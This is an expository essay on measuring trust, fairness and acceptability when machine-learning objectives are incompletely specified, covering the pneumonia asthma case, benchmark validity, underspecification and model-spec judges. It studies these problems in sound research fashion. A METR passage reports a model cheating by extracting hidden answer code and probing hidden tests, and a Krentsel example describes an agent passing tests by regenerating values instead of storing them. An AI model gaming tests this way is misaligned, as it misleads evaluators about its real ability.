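# Measuring trust, acceptability and fairness in machine learning when the problem is incompletely specified

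## Real tasks, formal objectives and measures

In machine learning, a computer fits a model to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to score credit applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients are in danger. Building a model requires an objective, the mathematical quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. People who use the model or are affected by its decisions usually also want it to be trustworthy, acceptable and fair, but nobody knows how to specify those demands in full. The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in 2017 that such a problem is incompletely specified, and that the gap in its formal statement hampers both training and evaluating the model. Testing that argument requires knowing what a model's score measures.

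### Training and held-out evaluation

In supervised learning, the kind that matters most here, the developer starts with examples that pair features x (a patient's age, temperature and blood results) with a label y (whether the patient died). A model f turns the features into a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ measures how much the prediction differs from the label, for instance 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The objective is the average loss over the examples, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it small.

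A model can achieve a small training loss by memorising, so the developer sets some examples aside beforehand and scores the finished model on those. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what this "holdout method" licenses. For n held-out examples the empirical error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and it serves as an estimate of the expected error

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

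the average loss over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. The estimate is sound if the held-out examples are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough of them. Weaker conditions will sometimes do, though the developer may then need a good deal more data.

Those formulas contain only predictions, labels and a loss function. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes the same observation about the usual metrics, and gives the example of a hiring model that ought to serve productivity, ethics and the law, although its developer can typically optimise only productivity directly. If the labels and the loss leave something out, two models that differ only in that respect get the same score. Claims that go beyond the dataset and its learning problem need further assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka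 want researchers to state those assumptions and gather evidence for them separately.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project led from the University of Pittsburgh tried to work out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment costs less, and hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems. The team used an existing database of patients from 78 American hospitals, covering July 1987 to December 1988. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports that 14,199 adults met the entry criteria, and that clinical experts chose 46 findings per patient that they knew or suspected were relevant to survival. The label recorded whether a patient died in hospital within 60 days, so patients who were discharged or transferred counted as alive even if they died afterwards.

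The team fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Its main measure was the share of predicted survivors who died. When the models predicted survival for anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent of patients, their error rates stayed within 1 per cent of one another. At 30 per cent, all eight rates were below 1.5 per cent.

The choice of objective caused problems even before anyone looked inside a model. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used a program that learns if-then rules. When they weighted both kinds of error equally, the program reached 89.9 per cent accuracy on the test patients by calling 98.9 per cent of them low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The clinicians wanted about 99 per cent of the "low risk" verdicts to be right. To achieve this,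 the researchers had to penalise a missed death 30 times as heavily as a false alarm. Accuracy, the field's default measure, then fell to 44.6 per cent, even though this was the clinically useful model.

The asthma fault was harder to see. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it, drawing on an earlier project that Rich Caruana had worked on. From one of the pneumonia datasets, a rule learner had produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would doubt this, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

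The most accurate models in the project were neural nets, whose many internal numbers nobody could read the way a doctor can read a rule. The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural nets had found it too. They knew several ways to fix that fault, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they decided against the neural nets because there might be similar faults they had no way to look for. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers went ahead only with models people could read, such as logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but it gives each feature a single weight, and a person can change the sign of that weight.

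Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model called a GA2M, which adds up separate contributions to the log-odds of death:

log-odds(death) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A doctor can view each fⱼ as a curve for one feature and each fᵢⱼ as a heat map for a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 56 such terms. The researchers compared it with four other models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

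| Model | How it predicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | One weight per feature | 0.843 |
| Random forest | Average of many decision trees | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | Many small models, each correcting the errors so far | 0.849 |
| GAM | One curve per feature | 0.854 |
| GA2M | Curves plus selected pairs of features | 0.858 |

The comparison includes no neural net, but the abstract of a later talk, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the new model performed as well as the best neural nets from the original project. The new model again had an asthma term that lowered the predicted risk, but an expert could delete the term or redraw its graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma,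 the cause was earlier or more aggressive care.

Testing the model on held-out patients could not have revealed this. Those patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them had received the same special care, and a model that used the pattern would if anything score better. The model estimated the probability of death given a patient's findings and the care that hospitals usually gave such patients, but doctors needed the probability of death if they sent the patient home. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged in 1995 that their data covered only inpatients and that they had to assume people at low risk in hospital would be at no higher risk outside it. The researchers therefore knew about the gap in general terms but had no list of the patients for whom it mattered.

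The case is often cited, but the evidence behind it is thin. Ambrosino and colleagues do not print the asthma rule. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how asthmatics with pneumonia fare without hospital care, and their data could not have provided any because it covered only inpatients. Their explanation is medically plausible, and the pattern appeared again in 2015, but no patient came to harm and nobody measured how many patients the rule would have harmed.

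### Four places where trust can break

*Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) divides a data analysis into four steps and argues that trust can fail at each one. Its running examples are a study of microcredit (small loans in developing countries) and a forecast of the 2020 American presidential election for *The Economist*.

The analyst first replaces a real-world goal with one defined on the available data. Economists want to know whether microcredit does people good. The microcredit study used seven randomised trials, each in a different country. All seven measured the profits of small businesses, five measured household consumption, and fewer measured anything like community health. Someone also had to decide whether to count a goat in rural Mexico as consumption or investment. The analyst must then generalise from those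 places and years to wherever the next lending programme will be. The asthma fault belongs at this step, because a goal about people at home became a goal about people in hospital. So does the pneumonia database's use of zero for both normal and missing values, which gave 91 per cent of the patients a recorded heart rate of 0, according to Caruana and colleagues.

The next step is to translate the task into a mathematical problem. The microcredit analysts estimated a mean effect, which is convenient and standard but can be positive even if a few borrowers gain a lot while others lose. A loss that counts every error as 1 is also convenient, but in real classification problems one kind of error is usually worse than the other. The 30-to-1 penalty in the pneumonia project corrected for this.

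An algorithm then has to solve the mathematical problem. For microcredit, this was a sampling method whose averages converge on the exact answer if it runs long enough, typically with no guarantee for any particular finite run. Last, the code has to carry out the algorithm. Months before the 2020 election, the *Economist* forecast gave Joe Biden a chance of more than 90 per cent. Its makers thought this was too confident, so they checked their work. They found bugs in the code and a poor model of how opinion and polling errors move together across states, and published a correction.

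Researchers give some of these steps more attention than others. Broderick and colleagues observe that much work goes into showing that an algorithm solves its stated problem, probably because that question has a relatively objective answer. In individual analyses, researchers less often check whether the stated problem matches the goal, because they must first define success for an ill-defined goal. In the pneumonia case, the rule learner, logistic regression and the GA2M all found the asthma pattern. A better algorithm or cleaner code would have changed nothing, because the pattern was a correct description of the data.

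### Constructs and proxies

Choosing a label or a score means choosing a measurement, and social scientists have a well-developed framework for understanding how measurements go wrong. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) apply it to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* by comparing a person's height with their socioeconomic status.

Height is about as easy as measurement gets. If h is the true height, the nth reading is

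ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is an error. Provided the ruler has no systematic bias, the errors cancel and the average of many readings closes in on h. Even so, someone has to decide whether shoes count, or whether sitting height matters more for a person who uses a wheelchair. The errors can misbehave too. On dating websites both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so anyone who treats self-reports as ruler readings gets a result that is skewed by sex.

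Socioeconomic status is a person's social and economic position relative to others. It is a construct, a property that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe, such as income, wealth, education and occupation. The simplest approach uses income as a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. If s is status, i is true income and î is recorded income, then using recorded income to measure status assumes both that î = i and that s = i. Better records help with the first assumption, but they cannot show whether status equals income or is related to it in some other way. Jacobs and Wallach note that one could equally assume i = 4s².

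The first assumption alone can do harm. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a rolling one-month window. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, the system could count the two payments as a monthly wage of £2,000 and cut the claimant's benefit.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. It is especially hard to establish for constructs such as fairness, because people disagree about what the word should mean. Even a precise measurement can have poor validity. Staff record deaths in hospital with very few mistakes, but when death in hospital was used as the label for pneumonia patients, it was a poor proxy for danger at home.

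### How well benchmarks measure what they name

Developers compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots, using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks are named after a construct, such as reasoning or harmlessness. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from articles at leading machine learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

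Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4 per cent of the articles. This figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. It is also somewhat uncertain, because a second reviewer read 46 of the articles and agreement with the first reading was moderate (a kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

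In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models in the same order. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight benchmarks with unusable rankings. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, produced similar rankings, but benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed just as well, so the different capability names may not refer to separate abilities. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing often agreed weakly or not at all. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

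BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, and its accuracy score is often the only bias measure in the documentation for commercial models. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reads poorly, and across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy did correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. General ability may explain part of this, since it raises scores on many tests and the analysis did not control for it.

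The method can also support the validity of a benchmark. Tests for over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, were clearly distinct from tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension. The weak agreement among the safety benchmarks is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues do not treat it as a sign of poor construction, because it may reflect safety concepts that have several dimensions. They also note that developers often don't define the concept precisely, which makes it hard to tell whether a benchmark measures it badly or people disagree about what the word means.

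## What it means for a problem to be incompletely specified

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls a problem incomplete when a gap in its formal statement biases the result by an amount nobody can calculate. A score can mislead in this way if it leaves out something people care about. A score can also mislead because it rests on too few cases, but the paper classes unknowns that come from small datasets or limited sensors as quantified variance, because their likely effect can be calculated. For example, when several sensors estimate a missile's position, the estimate may be off, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

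### Two models with the same score

Suppose a lender tests two models on 1,000 past applicants, 100 of whom belong to a minority. Model A makes 100 mistakes scattered at random, so about 10 of them fall on the minority. Model B also makes 100 mistakes, one on each minority applicant and none on anyone else. If p is the minority's share of applicants, a model's overall error is

R(f) = p × R_minority(f) + (1 − p) × R_others(f)

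Model A's overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1, and model B's is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The standard error of an estimate of this rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), which is about 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 applicants and 0.03 percentage points for a million. More data makes the lender more certain that both models are wrong 10 per cent of the time, but gives no reason to prefer either one.

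A lender who compared the two groups would see the difference at once and could add a penalty for it to the objective. The problem is incompletely specified because nobody has done so, perhaps because nobody thought of those applicants as a group. With more training data, the lender might find a third model that performs better than the other two, but the objective still would not measure how that model's mistakes were distributed between the groups.

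The same point holds more generally. If T(f) is the quantity people actually care about, and if it can be expressed as a number at all, then the error in using a test score to measure it has two parts:

R̂(f) − T(f) = [R̂(f) − R(f)] + [R(f) − T(f)]

Adding test cases shrinks the first bracket but does not change the second, and error bars describe only the first. In the pneumonia project, the second bracket was the difference between a patient's risk in hospital and the same patient's risk at home.

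### The five scenarios

Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations in which they think a problem is incomplete, and something different is missing in each. In scientific work, the missing part is the goal. A scientist may train a model to gain knowledge, but nobody has completely stated what knowledge is, so there is no formula for the training to maximise.

For safety, developers lack a full list of the ways a system can fail. They cannot try a semi-autonomous car in every situation, and they may be unable to flag every undesirable output. A software engineering framework in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these shortcomings. In it, a developer revises a program until an evaluator accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements, under a model of the environment where it will run. If the program breaks a requirement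 in a case the evaluator never tried, there is an evaluation gap, which a sound proof could in principle close. A requirement gap is a difference between the written requirements and what the people responsible want, and a model gap is a difference between the assumed environment and the real one. Developers who know that a car must not hit pedestrians but cannot test every street have an evaluation gap. Their problem is incompletely specified only if their model of the road omits something that matters or if they can't say which outputs are unacceptable.

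In ethics, the specification lacks a definition of the goal, such as fairness. A person may want loan decisions to be fair but be unable to express fairness in code. Developers who protect particular groups can still overlook other biases. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Nobody set out to build gender stereotypes into them, and people noticed the pattern in the data only afterwards.

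With mismatched objectives, the developer has a formal objective that is a proxy for the real goal. For example, a developer might optimise a clinical system for cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. The specification lacks an account of how the proxy relates to the real goal.

The fifth scenario is a trade-off between two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction. It is less clear that this one belongs on the list. Suppose g₁ measures accuracy, g₂ measures privacy, and everyone accepts both measures. A developer can train many models and plot the best accuracy available at each level of privacy. Any uncertainty about that curve is ordinary uncertainty, which more experiments will reduce. To pick a point on the curve, though, the developer needs something like

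g₁ + λg₂

where λ is the amount of accuracy people would give up for one more unit of privacy. Without λ, the developer can rank one model above another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. People want a decision that the formal statement does not settle, so the problem is incomplete.

An unspecified trade-off between goals is a milder case than the others, because the developer knows exactly what is missing, and it may be a single number, λ. The pneumonia researchers supplied that number with their 30-to-1 penalty. But Doshi-Velez and Kim add that people may have to decide such trade-offs case by case. λ then varies with the circumstances, and specifying how it varies may be as hard as defining fairness. Krentsel and colleagues also count such conflicts as requirement gaps, along with omissions, ambiguities and changes in what people want. In one of their examples,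 a strict limit on response time conflicts with a rule to encrypt every request, and nobody has said which takes priority.

An experiment with language models suggests how much can depend on the missing weights. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used data in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. They had a language model propose short principles to explain the choices, then applied each list of principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. Averaged over 18 combinations of datasets and models, the two procedures picked the same answer 73.4 per cent of the time, where coin flips would agree about half the time. Rewriting the weaker principles raised agreement to 78.4 per cent, so some of the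 disagreement came from vague wording rather than missing weights. Before the rewriting, the language model matched only 64.5 per cent of the original human choices, and the majority vote only 60.7 per cent.

### Underspecified training pipelines

Machine learning researchers also use "underspecification" in a narrower sense that is easy to confuse with incompleteness. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply it to a pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a model. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently in deployment.

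The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. In a simulation, they found two pairs of values that fitted the observed cases identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

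To look for the same effect in neural networks, they trained a model many times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. They confirmed that the copies scored nearly the same on ordinary held-out data. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one requirement.

Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on standard test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The evidence from ten classifiers of skin conditions was weaker. They differed in accuracy on patients with the same skin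 type, but chance could explain most of this variation, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

The clearest result for fairness came from BERT, a language model then in wide use. The researchers trained 100 versions to rate how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the versions' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. They measured how strongly the gap between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, and it was only weakly related to a version's score on the standard test (a rank correlation of 0.21). A developer could therefore have had a much less stereotyped model with little or no loss of accuracy, but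 nothing in the ordinary pipeline would have selected it.

The models in these experiments are now old, but later work has strengthened the general argument. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) forced models trained on the same data to rely on different features. In one case, three models gave identical answers to most questions about pictures while relying on different parts of the image. Teney and colleagues conclude that ordinary test scores cannot identify the model that will work best on different data without further assumptions, which could come from an expert or from additional test data.

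A pipeline can be underspecified even when the goal is complete. The epidemic forecaster knows to predict the number of future infections and lacks only the data to determine β and D. The asthma fault in the pneumonia project was the opposite problem. D'Amour and colleagues cite it as an example of a structural failure, where the best-scoring model must contain the fault because the training data don't match the intended use. The lender's two models show both problems, because the pipeline could return either model and the objective doesn't include the difference between them.

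A developer can also measure the variation that D'Amour and colleagues found by training 50 copies of a model and reporting the spread of their results on a stress test. This makes the variation a form of quantified uncertainty. But before running the test, someone must think of the requirement it checks.

### Probabilities over objectives

One could deny that incompleteness is a separate category at all. On this view, a developer who doesn't know the true objective can treat it like any other unknown. She lists candidate objectives U₁, …, Uₖ, gives each a probability pᵢ, and chooses the model f with the largest expected value:

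Σ pᵢ Uᵢ(f)

In the lending example, U₁ might be overall accuracy and U₂ might be accuracy minus a penalty for the difference between the two groups' error rates. The models score equally on U₁, and A scores higher on U₂. As long as p₂ is above zero, the calculation favors A, so the developer can protect the minority without being sure that equal error rates matter. She can also revise the probabilities when she sees which decisions people approve of. The objection therefore succeeds for gaps that people can describe, because writing down the alternatives turns part of the incompleteness into ordinary uncertainty.

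The reply is that the true objective may not be on the list. Bayes' rule updates each probability in proportion to how well a candidate predicts the evidence:

p(U | evidence) ∝ p(evidence | U) × p(U)

A candidate that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. As evidence accumulates, probability tends to concentrate on whichever listed candidate fits best, even if all of them are wrong. The developer's calculated uncertainty about the objective can shrink almost to nothing while the gap remains as large as before.

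The omitted item can be very ordinary. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it regenerated the benchmark's predictable values when they were requested instead of storing them. The requirements did not include keeping the values people gave the store, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to add this. A developer who had listed candidate objectives beforehand would probably have varied the importance of speed, memory and cost, and would have missed this requirement too.

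A defender of the objection can extend the list until it includes almost any objective. The list will then contain the true objective, but also many rivals that fit the same evidence. Krentsel and colleagues make this point about any model that learns to predict human judgements, since it could match every judgement on record and still diverge from people on new cases. Which objective ends up most probable depends on the starting probabilities, and choosing those means deciding again what people want. The developer could instead reserve some probability for "something else", but she can't calculate how well a model does by an objective she hasn't described, so the reserve can't help her rank the models. It can still justify caution, such as a rule that the system asks a person before doing anything irreversible.

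People also sometimes form their preferences only when they see a result. In another example from Krentsel and colleagues, someone realises only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that refunds need human approval. Before then, there may have been no settled preference to assign a probability to. What counts as uncertain rather than incomplete changes as people discover and describe what they want, and a probability distribution covers only what they have described so far.

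### How to score a model that cheats

Ambiguity about what should count as success can affect even an automatically scored test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On 26 June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

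| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software.

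Each interval quantifies uncertainty under an assumed scoring rule. Under the standard rule, the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates. Further runs could narrow all the intervals, but they would not determine which rule METR should use.

METR does not consider extracting the answer a legitimate way to do a task. But the time horizon is meant to measure ability, and a run in which the model cheated reveals little about whether it could have done the work honestly. Scoring the run as either a failure or a success means assuming an answer to that question. Dropping the run avoids the assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which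 OpenAI had supplied, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors.

### Whether written specifications settle compliance

Developers can try to fill such gaps by writing down more of what they want. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long document of principles and rules for how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a similar document called a constitution. Developers often use language models to judge whether answers follow such rules, and use the verdicts in training. If the rules were complete and clear, competent judges would usually reach the same verdict.

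*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) illustrates how a written rule can leave a problem incompletely specified. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple insisted on going down to the lobby. GPT-4 shut them in the elevator for their own safety, then later let them out on the grounds that confinement now threatened to do more harm than good. It made both decisions under the same wording of the law. Human laws are also open to interpretation, but legal systems limit this through detailed agency regulations, court precedent, and higher laws that override lower ones. He and colleagues find little comparable in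 the training of AI models.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. They gave three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the complete text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 per cent as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 flagged 35.5 per cent and Gemini 36.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of the answers, and the overall kappa was 0.42.

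In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude rated it a violation because leaving out two well-established theories made the curriculum less accurate. Both readings are defensible, and Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements they checked came from differences in interpretation rather than oversights.

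Sometimes the rules may leave no compliant answer. The judges' majority flagged the answers of all five OpenAI models as breaking the rules in 0.7 per cent of scenarios where the answers were similar, and in 9.7 per cent where they differed most, even though a wider range of answers ought to make it more likely that at least one is acceptable. In some of these scenarios, the principle "assume best intentions" conflicted with restrictions on risky information, so both helping and refusing broke a rule. Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to cause conflict, so the percentages do not measure how often this happens in everyday use.

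Judges also disagree with themselves. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six newer judge models 500 scenarios and a simplified version of the Model Spec with 57 rules. Each judge assessed the rules one at a time, in separate requests, and also assessed the whole set together. Since breaking any rule breaks the set, a judge is inconsistent on scenario s when

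Y_set(s) ≠ max Yᵢ(s)

where Y is 1 for a violation, 0 for none and ½ for unsure. With two rules, the judges were inconsistent in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios. With all 57 the range was 40 to 80 per cent. In one scenario, a chatbot told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

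Some of the increase may come simply from the number of checks. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 57 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 44 per cent of harmless scenarios. But verdicts on individual rules also changed, almost always towards leniency. The change was significant for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the judge. All six judges became more lenient about a rule against a model pursuing goals other than those it was given. This is not necessarily a mistake, since courts also read a provision in the light of those around it. Liao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to both the judges and the rules, because training a judge and rewriting the rules each reduced it.

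These studies mostly compare models with other models. They cannot easily do better because, as Liao and colleagues point out, the Model Spec has no "ground truth" to check a verdict against. Human labels do not solve the problem either. In *SpecEval* (2025), another test of models against their developers' written rules, one human annotator and one judge model agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.152), although one pair is limited evidence.

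Researchers can at least put a number on the disagreement. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a group of raters whether a rule permits each of a set of cases. If x̄ is the average answer for one case, where 1 means that the rule permits it and 0 that it does not, the disagreement is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The value of d is 1 for an even split, 0.36 for a nine-to-one split, and 0 for unanimity. The rule's ambiguity is the average of d across all cases. One of their examples is the classroom rule "students cannot use AI for their homework", applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material. The rule clearly doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't address it either, and a rater may hesitate to say that the rule permits it. Such hesitation also raises the score.

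Dong and colleagues stress that a score has meaning only relative to the chosen cases and raters. Like a probability distribution over listed objectives, the score quantifies part of a rule's incompleteness but does not detect omissions. Raters can agree completely about a rule that omits something people want. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user who lived in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The compliance check passed every answer because the Model Spec was not detailed enough to distinguish the helpful refusals from the bare ones.

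## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

When people must decide whether to use a system and nobody can write down everything it should do, they usually ask whether they can trust it. That question conflates trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is a person's attitude of expecting a system to do something while being vulnerable to its failure. Trustworthiness is the system's capacity to do it. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a recommendation. A patient may trust a useless diagnostic app, a doctor may distrust a good one, and a clerk whose employer requires him to follow a program's output relies on it whether or not he trusts it.

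### Trusting someone and merely relying on them

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier starts from the fact that people cannot guard everything they care about. When she travels, for example, she has to leave her rubber tree with someone, presumably someone she trusts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baier thinks disappointment is the appropriate response when someone we merely relied on fails us, whereas trust can be betrayed. An employer who watches a cashier all day may rely on her to hand over the takings, but he does not trust her.

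Many philosophers have since treated vulnerability to betrayal as the distinguishing feature of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier herself wrote more loosely that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Her wording suits machines better, because it would be odd to accuse a spreadsheet of betrayal, but someone who depended on it might well feel let down.

The concept of trustworthiness is hard to extend from people to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trustworthy person as competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. Philosophers disagree about whether the person also needs the right motive, such as caring about whoever trusts them. It is doubtful that software can be willing to do something, even when it is competent to do it.

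Many researchers who study automation start from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See. As Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, trust is the belief that an agent will help a person achieve their goals amid uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude influences reliance without determining it. Lee and See's model also connects trust with what the automation can do, and researchers call trust calibrated when the two match. People tend to misuse a system they trust too much, and to leave a useful system unused when they trust it too little.

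Better calibration does not always change behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke of an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. Information about the system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

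### What people trust a model to do

Lipton distinguishes several things people may mean when they say they trust a model. They may be confident that it is accurate, in which case a good enough test score should satisfy them without an explanation. They may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no purpose. Or they may be confident that the model will meet the real objective when it is used. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime so that police can decide where to send officers. Someone may trust its forecasts to be accurate without trusting it to account for racial bias in the data or for its own part in over-policing some neighbourhoods.

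People who say they trust a model may also mean that they are comfortable handing over control to it. This depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a clerk and a model each decide 80 of 100 cases correctly. If they make the same 20 mistakes, the office loses no accuracy by letting the model decide alone. If the model's 20 mistakes are all on cases the clerk gets right, at least one of them is right in every case, which is a good reason to keep the clerk.

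A held-out test measures a model's accuracy, and a questionnaire can measure how at ease people are with it. Comparing the model's mistakes with people's, case by case, shows what would be lost by handing over control, provided the labels are right. Confidence that the model meets the real objective is harder to check, because a test score leaves out whatever the formal objective leaves out.

### Trust that a contract will hold

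Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular. They call this a contract, which can cover any useful behaviour, such as giving correct answers, protecting privacy or not discriminating by race. Their definitions are:

- A model M is trustworthy to a contract C if it is capable of maintaining C.
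- A person H trusts M to C if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.
- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it.

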